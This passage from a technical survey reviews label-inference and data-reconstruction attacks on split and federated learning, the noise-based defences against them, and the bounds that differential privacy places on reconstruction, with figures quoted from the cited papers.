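| A | No | 0.10 | (2, 1) | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.22 |
| B | No | 0.20 | (1, 2) | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.45 |
| C | No | 0.05 | (1, 1) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.07 |
| D | Yes | 0.30 | (2, 2) | (−1.40, −1.40) | 1.98 |

The platform sees only the returned gradients, but the buyer's gradient differs from the others in both length and direction. Li and colleagues built one attack that uses length and another that uses direction.

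### Attacks on length and direction

The norm attack scores each user by the length of the gradient, and a longer gradient suggests a purchase. It works because models usually predict purchases with less confidence than non-purchases. Uninterested users almost never buy, while interested users buy only some of the time, so the model rarely gives a buyer a probability close to 1.

Unbalanced classes help the norm attack but aren't essential. Li and colleagues give an example in which half of all users buy, and all buyers and 10% of non-buyers are interested users. The best possible model predicts that interested users buy with probability 10/11 and everyone else with probability 0. The factor p − y then has size 1/11 for buyers and is zero for 90% of non-buyers. If the vectors ∇h(z) are about equally long, a random buyer has a longer gradient than a random non-buyer 90% of the time.

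The direction attack uses the cosine similarity between pairs of gradients. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the vectors ∇h(z) for two users always formed an acute angle, so two gradients had a positive similarity if the labels matched and a negative one if they differed. An attacker who knows that most users don't buy can label a user "no purchase" if the user's gradient has a positive similarity with most of the others. In the table, D's gradient has a negative similarity with all three others. The attack would still work if the model had been nearly certain about D. With p = 0.95, D's gradient would be (−0.10, −0.10), which is shorter than A's but still points the opposite way.

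Li and colleagues attribute the acute angles to activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU and the sigmoid. That can't be the whole explanation, because a network's weights can be negative. The angles were acute in their experiments but may not be in every network.

On Criteo, a large set of advertising records, the norm attack had an AUC above 0.9 at each of five checks during the first 500 training steps, and the direction attack had an AUC of 1. For the direction attack, the researchers gave the attacker the exact gradient of one buyer for comparison, which a real attacker would not start with. Both attacks also had an AUC close to 1 on photographs of skin lesions, where the label is a cancer diagnosis. The labels leaked even from the gradient at the feature party's first layer, after it had passed back through all the others.

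### Learning the labels by replaying the training

The norm and direction attacks handle only two classes. Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *ExPLoit*, present an attack that works with many. The feature party records the activations it sends and the gradients it receives. It then replays the training with a stand-in for the label party's layers and a guessed label for every example, both random at first. Each guess is a list of class probabilities. The attacker adjusts the stand-in and the guesses together to reduce a weighted sum of

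- the distance between the gradients from the replay and the recorded ones;
- the cross-entropy between the guessed labels and the stand-in's predictions, which makes the two agree and pushes each guess towards a single class;
- the difference between the overall mix of guessed labels and the true share of each class.

The attacker is passive and doesn't know the architecture of the label party's layers, but does know the number of classes and how common each one is. Knowing the class frequencies is often realistic, since average purchase rates and the prevalence of many diseases are public. The attacker tries up to 500 settings of the weights and step sizes and keeps the result whose gradients best match the returned ones, because it has no true labels to check against.

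After ten passes through the training data, ExPLoit recovered 99.53% of the labels on CIFAR-10, 94.38% on CIFAR-100 and 80.61% on Tiny ImageNet. The attack itself only sorts the examples into groups, and these figures assume that the attacker then assigns each group the correct label. The attacker can do this with one known example per class or, if the classes differ in size, by using the sizes of the groups.

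The attack works better late in training, because a fixed stand-in can't match layers that are still changing quickly. On CIFAR-100, it recovered only 30.65% of the labels after the first pass. That share also fell from 94.38% to 65.74% when the label party held more of the network. The stand-in resembled the label party's layers less closely in that test, so an attacker who tried several architectures might do better.

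UnSplit also has a version that infers labels by matching gradients, but it recovered only 10.99% of the CIFAR-10 labels, about as many as random guessing would. Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute their attack's advantage to the second and third terms in the sum. These terms matter on CIFAR-100, where removing both reduced accuracy to 20.38%. But on CIFAR-10 the attack recovered 99.84% of the labels without either term, so its advantage over UnSplit there probably comes from other differences, such as the search over settings.

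### Trying every combination

If the label party's data takes only a limited number of values, an attacker who knows its layers can try them all. Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning*, studied a server that runs the first and larger part of a network, while each user's device runs the last layers. The device holds the label and some private features, such as the user's age. It sends back a gradient, and the server, which knows the device's layers, recovers the private data with an attack called EXACT. The server

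1. lists every possible combination of private features and label;
2. calculates the gradient that each combination would have produced;
3. chooses the combination whose gradient is closest to the one it received.

Census records with four private features had 840 possible combinations, so at 20 milliseconds per combination, one record took 16.8 seconds. Unlike ExPLoit, this search can't get stuck on a poor solution, but the number of combinations multiplies with every extra feature.

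Qiu and colleagues tested the attack on census records, a bank's marketing data and clicks on online advertisements. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The attack scored 1 for the labels on all three datasets. For the private features, it scored at least 0.93 on the census and bank data and at least 0.80 on the clicks. When seven census features were private, their scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.81, but the label score was still 1. This fits the formula for g, in which changing the label reverses the gradient. Many combinations of features, however, may produce nearly the same gradient.

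### Inferring labels from activations

A feature party can also infer labels from the layers it trained using the gradients, rather than from the individual gradients themselves. If these layers now separate buyers from non-buyers, their activations should cluster by label.

*Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced *model completion*, an attack that needs a few examples with known labels. The attacker adds new final layers to its own trained layers and fine-tunes them together on these examples to get a complete classifier. This classifier can also label new records, whereas ExPLoit finds only the labels of training examples. A simpler attack needs no labels and uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the activations into as many groups as there are classes.

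Kariyappa and Qureshi tested model completion with four labelled images per class, and it recovered 75.1% of the labels on Fashion-MNIST, 61.3% on CIFAR-10, 15.3% on CIFAR-100 and 6.9% on Tiny ImageNet. The attack can only be as accurate as the classifier the attacker trains, so it is much weaker than ExPLoit on harder tasks.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, dispute the usual explanation of why these two attacks work. Vertical federated learning is the general term for training in which the parties hold different data about the same people. They argue that the attacks succeed because the inputs already fall into groups that match the labels. Pictures of sevens, for example, look alike whether or not anyone has labelled them. On their account, the feature party's layers mostly extract features and learn little about the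 labels, while the label party's layers connect those features to labels.

Part of their evidence is an estimate of the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Its peak was 13 to 307 times higher in the label party's layers than in the feature party's. They also offer a proof that mutual information can only stay the same or rise from layer to layer, but the proof treats the label as something the network produces. A true label exists independently of the network, and a layer computed from an input can't contain more information about the label than the input does. The measured rise probably means the information becomes easier to detect in later layers.

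Liu and colleagues then changed the tasks so that the labels no longer matched the natural groups, for example by training networks to tell odd digits from even ones. On MNIST, both attacks worked almost as well as before: model completion got 93% of the odd–even labels right, compared with 93.9% of the original labels, and clustering got 85%, compared with 85.5%. The odd–even figures are converted from the reported 18.7% and 17.0%, which Liu and colleagues had rescaled to allow for the smaller number of classes. They divided each accuracy by the 50% that guessing would achieve on two classes and multiplied by the 10% it would achieve on ten, so even a perfect attack would score only 20%.

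Some of the other results do support their account. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, clustering's score fell from 20.5% to 9.6% on the rescaled measure, where guessing scores 10%. But the MNIST results suggest the feature party's layers can learn a lot about labels that don't match the obvious groups.

Liu and colleagues propose protecting labels by moving the cut layer earlier, so that the label party holds more of the network. Moving it by three layers reduced the accuracy of clustering from 73% to 21% on SVHN and from 95% to 86% on MNIST. The accuracy of model completion fell less, from 84% to 65% on SVHN and from 96% to 94% on MNIST. The trained network was about as accurate as before, and other defences, including noise, worked better. But the usual advice for protecting inputs is to give the feature party more layers, so Liu and colleagues recommend a balance.

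They also suggest that attacks on gradients may be weaker than people think, because sorting gradients by class worked poorly even on MNIST. This result doesn't apply directly to ExPLoit, which searches for labels that reproduce the gradients. They found that the new tasks had almost no effect on attacks based on the sign of the gradient.

### Noise in the direction that matters

The label party can add noise to each gradient before returning it. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, most of it has no effect on the direction attack, which depends on a single direction. For the skin-lesion network, which had 1,600 activations at the cut layer, Li and colleagues added noise whose total length was typically more than four times that of the longest gradient in the batch. Along any one direction, the noise's standard deviation was only about 11% of that gradient's length,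 and the attack's AUC stayed above 0.9.

Li and colleagues therefore designed Marvell, which chooses separate noise for each class. It aims to limit the AUC of the best possible attack rather than of a particular one. Let K be the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the classes' noisy gradients, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. If K is below 4, no way of scoring the gradients can have an AUC above

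1/2 + √K/2 − K/8

For K = 0.04, the limit is about 0.6. Marvell fixes the total amount of noise and looks for the shape that makes K smallest. If each class's gradients follow a normal distribution, as Marvell assumes, the best noise is concentrated along the line between the two classes' average gradients, and one class may also receive some noise in every direction.

With enough noise, Marvell brought the AUC of both attacks close to 0.5 on the skin-lesion data. For the same loss of model quality, Marvell almost always gave more protection than equal noise. A simpler method did about as well in these tests. It adds noise along each gradient's own line until the gradient's expected squared length matches that of the longest gradient in the batch. However, this method offers no bound against other attacks and has no setting for trading accuracy against privacy.

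Marvell's bound applies to a single gradient and depends on how well the normal distribution fits. The label party adds fresh noise each time it uses an example, so an attacker who stores all the gradients for one user might average out some of that noise. Li and colleagues leave attacks that use past gradients as an open question.

Yang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Label Protection in Split Learning*, start from a stronger attacker who knows the label party's layers. This attacker can calculate g₀ and g₁, the gradients for the two possible labels, and choose whichever is closer to the one it received. Only noise along the line from g₀ to g₁ can affect that choice. Their method, GradPerturb, therefore sends

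g_y + u · (g_other − g_y)

where g_y is the gradient for the true label, g_other is the gradient for the other label, and u is a random number. They draw u from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with scale 1/ε. On this line the two gradients are exactly one unit apart, so changing the label shifts the distribution by one unit and changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. This is label DP in its local form, and it needs no clipping because the distance is always one unit.

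To cover all of training, the label party also has to perturb the updates to its own layers. Adding the noise at its last hidden layer perturbs both these updates and the returned gradients, and keeps the total at ε. The proof assumes that training uses each example once. If an example is repeated, the label party must reuse the same u so that the attacker cannot average the noise away.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on two advertising datasets. The table shows the AUC of the attacker who knows the label party's layers, next to the model's test AUC.

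| ε | Attack, Avazu | Model, Avazu | Attack, Criteo | Model, Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.524 | 0.669 | 0.524 | 0.710 |
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.742 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| 10 | 0.962 | 0.752 | 0.997 | 0.778 |

Without noise, the model's AUC on Avazu was also 0.752, so an ε of 1 had little effect on accuracy while giving partial protection. At that setting, the norm attack had an AUC of only 0.578 on Avazu, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated the protection.

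Equal noise in every direction worked about as well as GradPerturb here, unlike in the tests of Marvell. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues added the noise at a layer with at most 128 values, so there were fewer directions where noise would be wasted.

### How much noise is enough

Kariyappa and Qureshi found that adding noise to protect the labels could greatly reduce the network's accuracy. They clipped each gradient to a length of at most 1 and added Gaussian noise of various strengths. On CIFAR-10, noise that reduced ExPLoit's label recovery by 79% also reduced test accuracy by 38%. On Fashion-MNIST, a 51.8% reduction in label recovery came with only a 2.26% reduction in accuracy. Qiu and colleagues clipped gradients to half their length and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 times the clipping bound. This lowered the model's AUC by at most 0.01, while EXACT's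 F1 score for the label fell from 1 to 0.55 on the census data, 0.39 on the bank data and 0 on the click data.

The difference is partly due to the data. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest that noisy gradients damage the feature party's layers, and that this matters more for complex images. The smaller loss of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, which has simple greyscale pictures, supports this. Qiu and colleagues used tables with two classes, where the noise probably matters even less.

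But the data can't explain why so little noise stopped EXACT. With two classes, the possible gradients for a record point in opposite directions. If both are longer than the clipping bound C, clipping leaves them 2C apart. That distance is 200 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.01C, so an attacker who compared the received gradient with the right candidates would almost never choose the wrong label. On the advertising data of Yang and colleagues, an attacker who knew the label party's layers still had an AUC of about 0.7 when the scale of the noise equalled the distance between the two gradients.

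EXACT probably failed because it didn't allow for the clipping. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the attack compares the clipped gradient it receives with unclipped candidate gradients, so even the correct combination matches poorly. With the defence in place, EXACT's F1 score for gender in the census data was 0.37, while a simple method that used only the server's own features and no gradient scored 0.79, which supports this explanation. If an attacker also clipped the candidates, or compared only the gradients' directions, the small amount of noise would do little to protect the labels.

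Gradient noise protects against model completion and clustering only indirectly, by making the feature party's layers worse. On Fashion-MNIST, where those layers stayed good, the noise weakened both attacks less than it weakened ExPLoit.

### Decoy rows in a split language model

A gradient can also reveal whether an example affects the loss. In *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, Politis and Pappas (2026) examined a U-shaped system in which a client rents a cloud server to train the middle layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In each training step, the client sends the server 80 rows of activations, of which 32 belong to the text it is training on and 48 are decoys from elsewhere in its data. The client also compresses the activations, rotates them and adds noise.

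The client leaves the decoys out of the loss, so the gradient it sends to the server for each decoy is exactly zero. The server can find the real rows by their non-zero gradients. This worked on all 4,096 frames in each of nine runs. The system had passed its original privacy evaluation, which tested only the activations.

The attacker could identify the real rows but recover little of their text. With the gradients, it identified tokens correctly about 0.9 percentage points more often than by always guessing the most common token, which is right 5–6% of the time. It recovered no rare tokens. Because the main configuration also reduced the model's quality too much to be useful, Politis and Pappas repeated the test with fewer layers on the server, which kept quality within their limit. In all six runs, this setup passed the privacy test against an attack on the activations alone but failed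 it against an attack that also used the gradients.

To fix this, they clipped each row's gradient to a length of 0.01 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0035 to each of its 64 values. The zeros disappeared, and the server could no longer use them to identify the real rows in any of 1,024 frames in each of three runs. The attacks on the text also did no better than guessing. The fix raised the model's cross-entropy loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the model assigns about 1% less probability to the correct token on average.

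A test for exact zeros will fail once every row contains noise, so this result doesn't rule out other ways of finding the decoys. If a real row's gradient reaches the clipping bound, its noisy version is on average about 6% longer than a decoy's. That difference is small compared with the random variation between rows, but an attacker might be able to combine it with other evidence over many training steps. Politis and Pappas did not measure such attacks.

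## What differential privacy guarantees against reconstruction

Testing a noise defence shows only whether it stops the attacks tested, whereas theorems about differential privacy (DP) cover every possible attack. But each theorem has its own assumptions, and the protection it guarantees depends on what the attacker already knows as well as on the noise.

DP limits how well anyone can tell whether a record was in the dataset, but that is often not the information that needs protecting. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, point out that membership of a social network is usually public, while the photos and messages its members share privately are not. With a small ε, DP hides both a record's presence and its contents. Accurate models usually need a larger ε, and showing how well DP still protects the contents then requires a separate argument.

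### Reconstruction robustness

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, proposed a definition called reconstruction robustness. It has four ingredients:

- an attacker who knows every record except one, as well as the training method and everything it released;
- a prior, which gives the probability of each possible value of the missing record;
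- an error measure, with a threshold η at or below which a reconstruction counts as a success;
- a cap γ on the probability of success.

A training method is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no attack can reconstruct a record with error at most η with probability above γ, whatever the other records are. The error could be the distance between the original image and the reconstruction, or whether the attacker got the digits on a number plate wrong. Balle and colleagues regard the choice of error measure and threshold as a policy question, because it depends on what would harm the person concerned.

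Few real attackers know all the records but one. Balle and colleagues chose this attacker because a defence that withstands it also withstands weaker ones, and because the same knowledge is implicit in the definition of DP. The assumption is more plausible in federated learning, where a server could enrol fake clients, whose data it knows, so that only one client is real. In *Attaxonomy*, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) still consider this attacker far too strong to guide the choice of ε in many settings. They extended reconstruction robustness to attackers who know only the distribution the data came from, and proved that robustness against these attackers is a strictly weaker requirement.

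### What an attacker can guess without seeing anything

Some reconstructions succeed without any leak. If an attacker has narrowed a record down to 1,000 equally likely candidates, a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time. Balle and colleagues define the prior-only baseline, written k here, as the highest probability of success for an attacker who ignores the release and always gives the same answer. For a method with δ = 0, they prove that seeing the release raises the probability of success to at most

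e^ε · k

*Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) shows that for other values of δ the limit is e^ε · k + δ. With 1,000 candidates and ε = 1, the limit is a success rate of about 0.27%. At ε = 10 it is above 100%, so it no longer restricts the attacker's success rate.

Even a huge ε can be protective if the baseline is very low. Suppose an attacker knows only that a CIFAR-10 image, treated as a point with 3,072 coordinates, lies somewhere in a ball, and succeeds by guessing within half the ball's radius of that point. The baseline is then 0.5 to the power of 3,072, or about e^−2129, and an ε of 1,000 would still leave the attacker no realistic chance. Balle and colleagues prove a general version of this result and offer it as one explanation of why their own attack failed at large values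 of ε. A real attacker would at least know that the image is a photograph, which raises the baseline enormously.

A success rate therefore means little without its baseline. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, subtract the baseline from the success rate and call the difference the advantage. For the state-level results of the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6, they show that the advantage is at most 52 percentage points, whatever the baseline. An older analysis gave an upper limit of 99.

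For an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues put the advantage at almost nothing. But an attacker who always answers "no" is already right 99.99% of the time, so no release could raise that by more than 0.01 percentage points. Like label accuracy, this measure is uninformative when one answer is rare. Kulynych and colleagues also warn that an organisation could make a release look safer than it is by assuming too low a baseline.

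### The bound for one noisy release

For Gaussian noise there is a much tighter limit than e^ε · k + δ. Suppose a release is a list of numbers, such as a sum of clipped gradients, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on each number. Let D be the sensitivity, the farthest that including the missing record can move the list. For a sum of clipped gradients, D is the clipping bound C. The attacker can calculate what the other records contributed and subtract it, which leaves the target's contribution plus noise.

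The proof compares this release with an imaginary one that leaves the target out.

1. The imaginary release contains nothing about the target, so an attack on it succeeds with probability at most k.
2. Including the target moves the centre of the noise by at most D and doesn't change its shape.
3. For a given target, certain releases lead the attack to the right answer. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, a set of releases gains the most probability from the move if it consists of everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. Only the noise along that one direction then matters.
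4. If the set had probability k before the move, its boundary was −s·Φ⁻¹(k) from the old centre. The boundary is now closer by up to D, so the probability of success is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(k) + D/s)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The probabilities in step 1 may differ between targets, but their average is at most k. Because the formula's curve bends downwards, the average success can't exceed the formula's value at k. Hayes and colleagues proved the general version of this argument, and Kaissis and colleagues gave the formula for Gaussian noise. Kulynych and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of DP, to re-identification and to guessing a single attribute.

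The table shows the highest possible chance of picking the right record from a list of equally likely candidates when δ = 0.00001 and the Gaussian mechanism adds the textbook amount of noise, s = 4.84·D/ε.

| Candidates | Without the release | ε = 1 (s = 4.84D) | ε = 10 (s = 0.484D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 58% | 98% |
| 10 | 10% | 14% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.4% |

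A random guess among 1,000 candidates is right 0.1% of the time, and Φ⁻¹(0.001) is −3.09. At ε = 1, D/s is 0.21, so the attacker's chance of being right is Φ(−2.88), or about 0.2%. At ε = 10, D/s is 2.07, and the chance is Φ(−1.02), or about 15%. The attacker would still be wrong most of the time, but 150 times more likely to be right than with a random guess. The guarantee is weakest when the attacker has only a few candidates left, as with a yes-or-no diagnosis.

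The textbook noise formula is proven only for ε below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that the formula can't hold for all larger values and derived the exact condition the noise must meet. At ε = 1 the formula adds more noise than necessary, since about 3.7D would be enough. At ε = 10 it adds 0.484D, slightly less than the roughly 0.50D required, which gives a δ of about 0.000023 instead of 0.00001. Raising the noise to 0.50D lowers the attacker's best chance in the example only from 15% to 14%.

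The bound covers only releases that contain the noise, so under central DP it doesn't limit what the server can learn. If clients clip each example's gradient and add the noise themselves, the bound also holds against an active server, because clipping limits the gradient's length whatever parameters the server sends. A paper that reports breaking DP contradicts the bound only if its clipping and noise met these conditions.

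### Repeated releases

Federated clients usually send many messages about the same records. Kaissis and colleagues show that N releases with equal Gaussian noise are equivalent to one release with D/s multiplied by √N. The random errors partly cancel when the attacker averages the releases, while the target's contribution stays. Here is the limit for 1,000 candidates when every release has the noise level for ε = 1:

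| Releases | Highest chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% |

One hundred releases give the same 15% as a single release at ε = 10, because √100 · 0.21 is 2.1, almost exactly the value of D/s in that case. The exact condition gives a total ε of about 10 for the hundred releases, whereas adding up their individual values of ε would give 100, which suggests no protection at all. After 1,000 releases there is almost no guarantee left, even though each release was well protected.

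This calculation assumes the target contributes to every release. If each step uses a random sample of the records, the attacker doesn't know which steps include the target, and the limit is lower for the same noise.

### How close attacks come to the bound

Hayes and colleagues studied DP-SGD, the standard method of training with clipped gradients and added noise, against an attacker who sees the noisy gradient at every step. They first tried a gradient-matching search that used no prior knowledge of the data except the permitted range of pixel values. It started working only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. These results might suggest that an ε of 10 or even 100 is safe.

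They then gave the attacker ten candidate images, one of which was the target. For each candidate, the new attack

1. computes the clipped gradient the candidate would have produced at each step;
2. subtracts the known records' gradients from what the training released;
3. multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results over all steps;
4. picks the candidate with the highest total.

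On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded almost as often as the theory allows at ε = 1, 10 and 100. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, and only its last layer was trained on the private images. Its accuracy was 61.9% at ε = 1 and 89.1% at ε = 10, compared with 93.9% without noise. For an attacker with ten candidate images, the Gaussian formula limits the chance of picking the right one to roughly 15% at ε = 1 and 80% at ε = 10. At ε = 10, where the model was accurate enough to be useful, an attacker with a short list therefore had a very good chance of finding the right image, a risk that a search without a prior would have missed.

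The gap between attack and bound widened as ε and the number of candidates grew, though it stayed fairly small for ε below 10 and up to about 1,000 candidates. It also widened when most gradients were shorter than the clipping threshold, because those gradients changed the release by less than D and the noise hid them better than the bound accounts for.

### Equal epsilon, unequal protection

Two training runs with the same ε and δ can protect the contents of a record unequally. Hayes and colleagues fixed ε at 4, δ at 0.00001 and the number of steps at 100, and varied the share of the data that each step used, adjusting the noise to keep ε the same. With ten candidates, the results were:

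| Share of data per step | Bound | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 15% |
| 99% | 35% | 32% |

Blind guessing succeeds 10% of the time, so the gain over guessing was more than four times as large in the second run as in the first. Kaissis and colleagues explain that two methods give the same protection only if they match at every possible pair of ε and δ. These two runs match at only one pair. An attacker's best chance depends on k, and the part of the full privacy curve that determines it also varies with k.

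Reconstruction risk is therefore better calculated directly from the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps than from a reported ε. This can also reduce the amount of noise needed. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify sentences as positive or negative, and limited the attacker's advantage to 15 percentage points at any baseline. Their calculation required about 20% less noise than an earlier method, which raised the model's accuracy from 52% to 70%.

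Margaryan and Gupta (2026), in *Ball Differential Privacy*, reduce the noise by narrowing the guarantee. Ordinary DP has to hide the replacement of a record by any other, but their version hides only replacements within a chosen distance r. An attacker may therefore learn roughly what a record is like but has difficulty telling it from similar ones. On BANKING77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, accuracy at ε = 2 rose from 27% to 64% with the smallest radius they tested. The guarantee doesn't protect labels, and the proof applies to simple models with a single best solution, trained on embeddings from a public network, with noise added to the finished parameters.

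For a given ε, δ and number of candidates, a smaller radius does not change the numerical bound. With ten candidates and δ = 0.000001, the bound is 60% at ε = 8, 92% at ε = 16 and 99.95% at ε = 32.

### When the privacy budget reaches the size of the data

The shortlist calculations describe an attacker who already knows a great deal. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli, 2026) finds that the privacy loss needed to reconstruct a whole record, when nearly all its values are unknown, depends on d, the number of values in the record.

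They measure privacy loss by ρ, the budget in a variant of differential privacy called zero-concentrated DP. For one Gaussian release, ρ = D²/(2s²), and the total budget for successive releases is the sum of their individual budgets. The textbook noise gives a ρ of about 0.02 at ε = 1 and 2.1 at ε = 10.

A release with budget ρ reveals at most ρ nats of information about the record, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The less an attacker learns, compared with the initial uncertainty, the larger the error must be. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that the average squared error, divided by the record's average squared length, is at least

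(1/(2πe)) · exp(2(h − ρ)/d)

where h is the entropy of the record, a measure of how uncertain its values are beforehand, after rescaling them so that their average square is 1. If the values are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expression simplifies to exp(−2ρ/d). At ρ = d/10, the relative error is then at least 82%, where 100% is what an attacker would get by answering all zeros. At ρ = d the minimum is 14%, and at ρ = 2d it is 2%.

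This limit applies to every attack and every training method with budget ρ. It assumes that the target's inputs are independent of all the other records, and it is useful at budgets approaching d only if the entropy grows in proportion to d. With a list of 1,000 candidate images, the entropy doesn't grow with d, since choosing among them takes only 6.9 nats however many pixels each image has. A ρ of 2.1 can therefore raise an attacker's chance of picking the right image from 0.1% to 15%, but it is far too small to reveal an unknown photograph.

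To show that reconstruction becomes possible above the transition, they built an attack on linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. At the best weights, the slopes from all the records and from the penalty on large weights add up to zero. An attacker who knows the other records can therefore calculate the missing contribution, which points in the direction of the target's inputs. Noise on the released weights makes this direction less accurate, and the squared error is proportional to d/ρ, so it falls as ρ increases.

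The proof that the attack works needs more assumptions than the proof of the lower limit. It assumes that the inputs have no extreme values, the labels contain random noise, the number of records is at least comparable to d, and the training settings are in a suitable range. The attack recovers the record's direction but not its overall brightness or sign, so the attacker has to choose between an image and its negative.

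In experiments on photographs of elephants and pandas, the error fell at about the same value of ρ/d at several resolutions. For 64 × 64 colour images, d is 12,288, and a ρ of that size corresponds to an ε of roughly 13,000. But neighbouring pixels are similar, so real images have far fewer independent values than pixels. If the attacker knows a lower-dimensional space that contains all the data, the error falls at a smaller ρ, set by the dimension of that space instead of d. No one has proved a matching attack for neural networks, and even for linear models the theory gives only the scale of a safe budget. The average error over all pixels can also stay high while a small sensitive detail leaks.

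### Error compared with the best prior-only guess

The entropy of real photographs has no simple formula. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, estimate it from sample images and use it to limit reconstruction from DP-SGD. Their attacker sees the model after every step and knows all the other training records, as well as the distribution the images came from. The method

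1. uses the sampling rate and noise at each step to calculate γ, a limit on the number of bits that the whole training run reveals about one record;
2. estimates h, the entropy of an image in bits, and lowers the estimate to allow for sampling error with 95% confidence;
3. calculates the smallest possible average squared error from h − γ;
4. divides it by the error of the best guess without the training run, which is the average image, and takes the square root.

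A ratio of 1 means training gives the attacker no help, and a ratio of 0 would allow a perfect copy. This kind of entropy requires continuous values, so the method adds a little artificial noise to the images in the calculation and subtracts its effect at the end. Training doesn't use this noise. The result covers attacks that exploit a prior, unlike the usual Fisher information bounds, which other researchers have applied to activations.

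On CelebA, the ratio was at least 0.513 at ε = 16, and the model's accuracy was 96.1%, about one point lower than when trained without noise. At ε = 8, the minimum ratio was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four image datasets tested. A ratio of 0.513 means that the PSNR of an attacker's reconstruction, calculated from the average squared error, can be at most 5.8 decibels higher than that of the average face. This limit doesn't show that the person would be unrecognisable.

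The same method works with other measures of error, such as LPIPS, for which the minimum ratio on CelebA at ε = 16 was 0.588. Attacks in the experiments did worse than the bounds allow. Much of this gap arises because the calculation divides each image into blocks and assumes, for every block, that all the leaked information is about that block.

The limit applies to the average over the population, so some records may leak much more than the limit. It also assumes that pixels take a finite number of values, as they do in digital images, and that records are independent draws from the same distribution. Thirty photographs of one person on a phone are not independent, because an attacker who knows twenty-nine of them can already make a good guess at the thirtieth.

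## Noise on gradients in federated learning, tested against attacks

Several recent papers report recovering recognisable images from gradients with added privacy noise, some at ε = 1. The Gaussian bound should rule out many of these results, so the noise was probably weaker than the stated ε implies. Checking this requires knowing how much noise each experiment added, which the papers don't always make clear.

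### What noise does to a search and to a division

The attacker searches for an image whose gradient matches the one the client shared. Once the client adds noise to that gradient, the true image is no longer the best match. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the new best match as a distorted version of the private image. A better optimiser only gets closer to this distorted version.

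In exact calculation, the attacker recovers an input x by dividing a neuron's weight gradient, c·x, by its bias gradient, c. Noise distorts the result most when c is close to zero. Suppose the true pixel value is 0.5 and noise adds 0.03 to both gradients. If c is −0.4, the attacker divides −0.17 by −0.37 and gets 0.46, which is close. If c is −0.04, the attacker divides 0.01 by −0.01 and gets −1.

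In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) added the same noise to every gradient and found that some images could be reconstructed much more clearly than others. Clipping limits the length of the whole gradient, so a single neuron can still have a large gradient if the others are small. The image at that neuron is then easier to recover. Film reviews that the model already classified correctly were sometimes hard to recover because their gradients were close to zero.

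### Noise compared with the length of a gradient

Suppose a client clips one example's gradient to length 1 and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of its P entries. The noise then has a length of about s·√P. A ResNet-18 has 11.7 million parameters, so √P is about 3,420. The textbook formula gives s = 0.484 at ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, so the noise is roughly 1,660 times as long as the gradient. At ε = 1, the noise is ten times as long as at ε = 10.

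At ε = 10, the cosine between the noisy message and the true gradient is only about 0.0006, but the message still contains information about the image. For the gradient of an unrelated image, the cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.0003, so the right image stands out by about two standard deviations, however large the network is. Hayes and colleagues showed that this helps an attacker a great deal when there are ten candidate images. It is almost useless in a search over all possible images, because a vast number of wrong ones match the noisy message better by chance.

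Ordinary searches do fail under this kind of noise. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, attacked a small convolutional network using handwritten digits from MNIST. Without noise, the SSIM of the reconstruction came close to 1. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the search returned only static. They chose starting weights from which the search succeeded without noise, so poor starting weights don't explain the failure. But the attack was weak. It often stalled or diverged in their other tests and struggled with larger or colour images.

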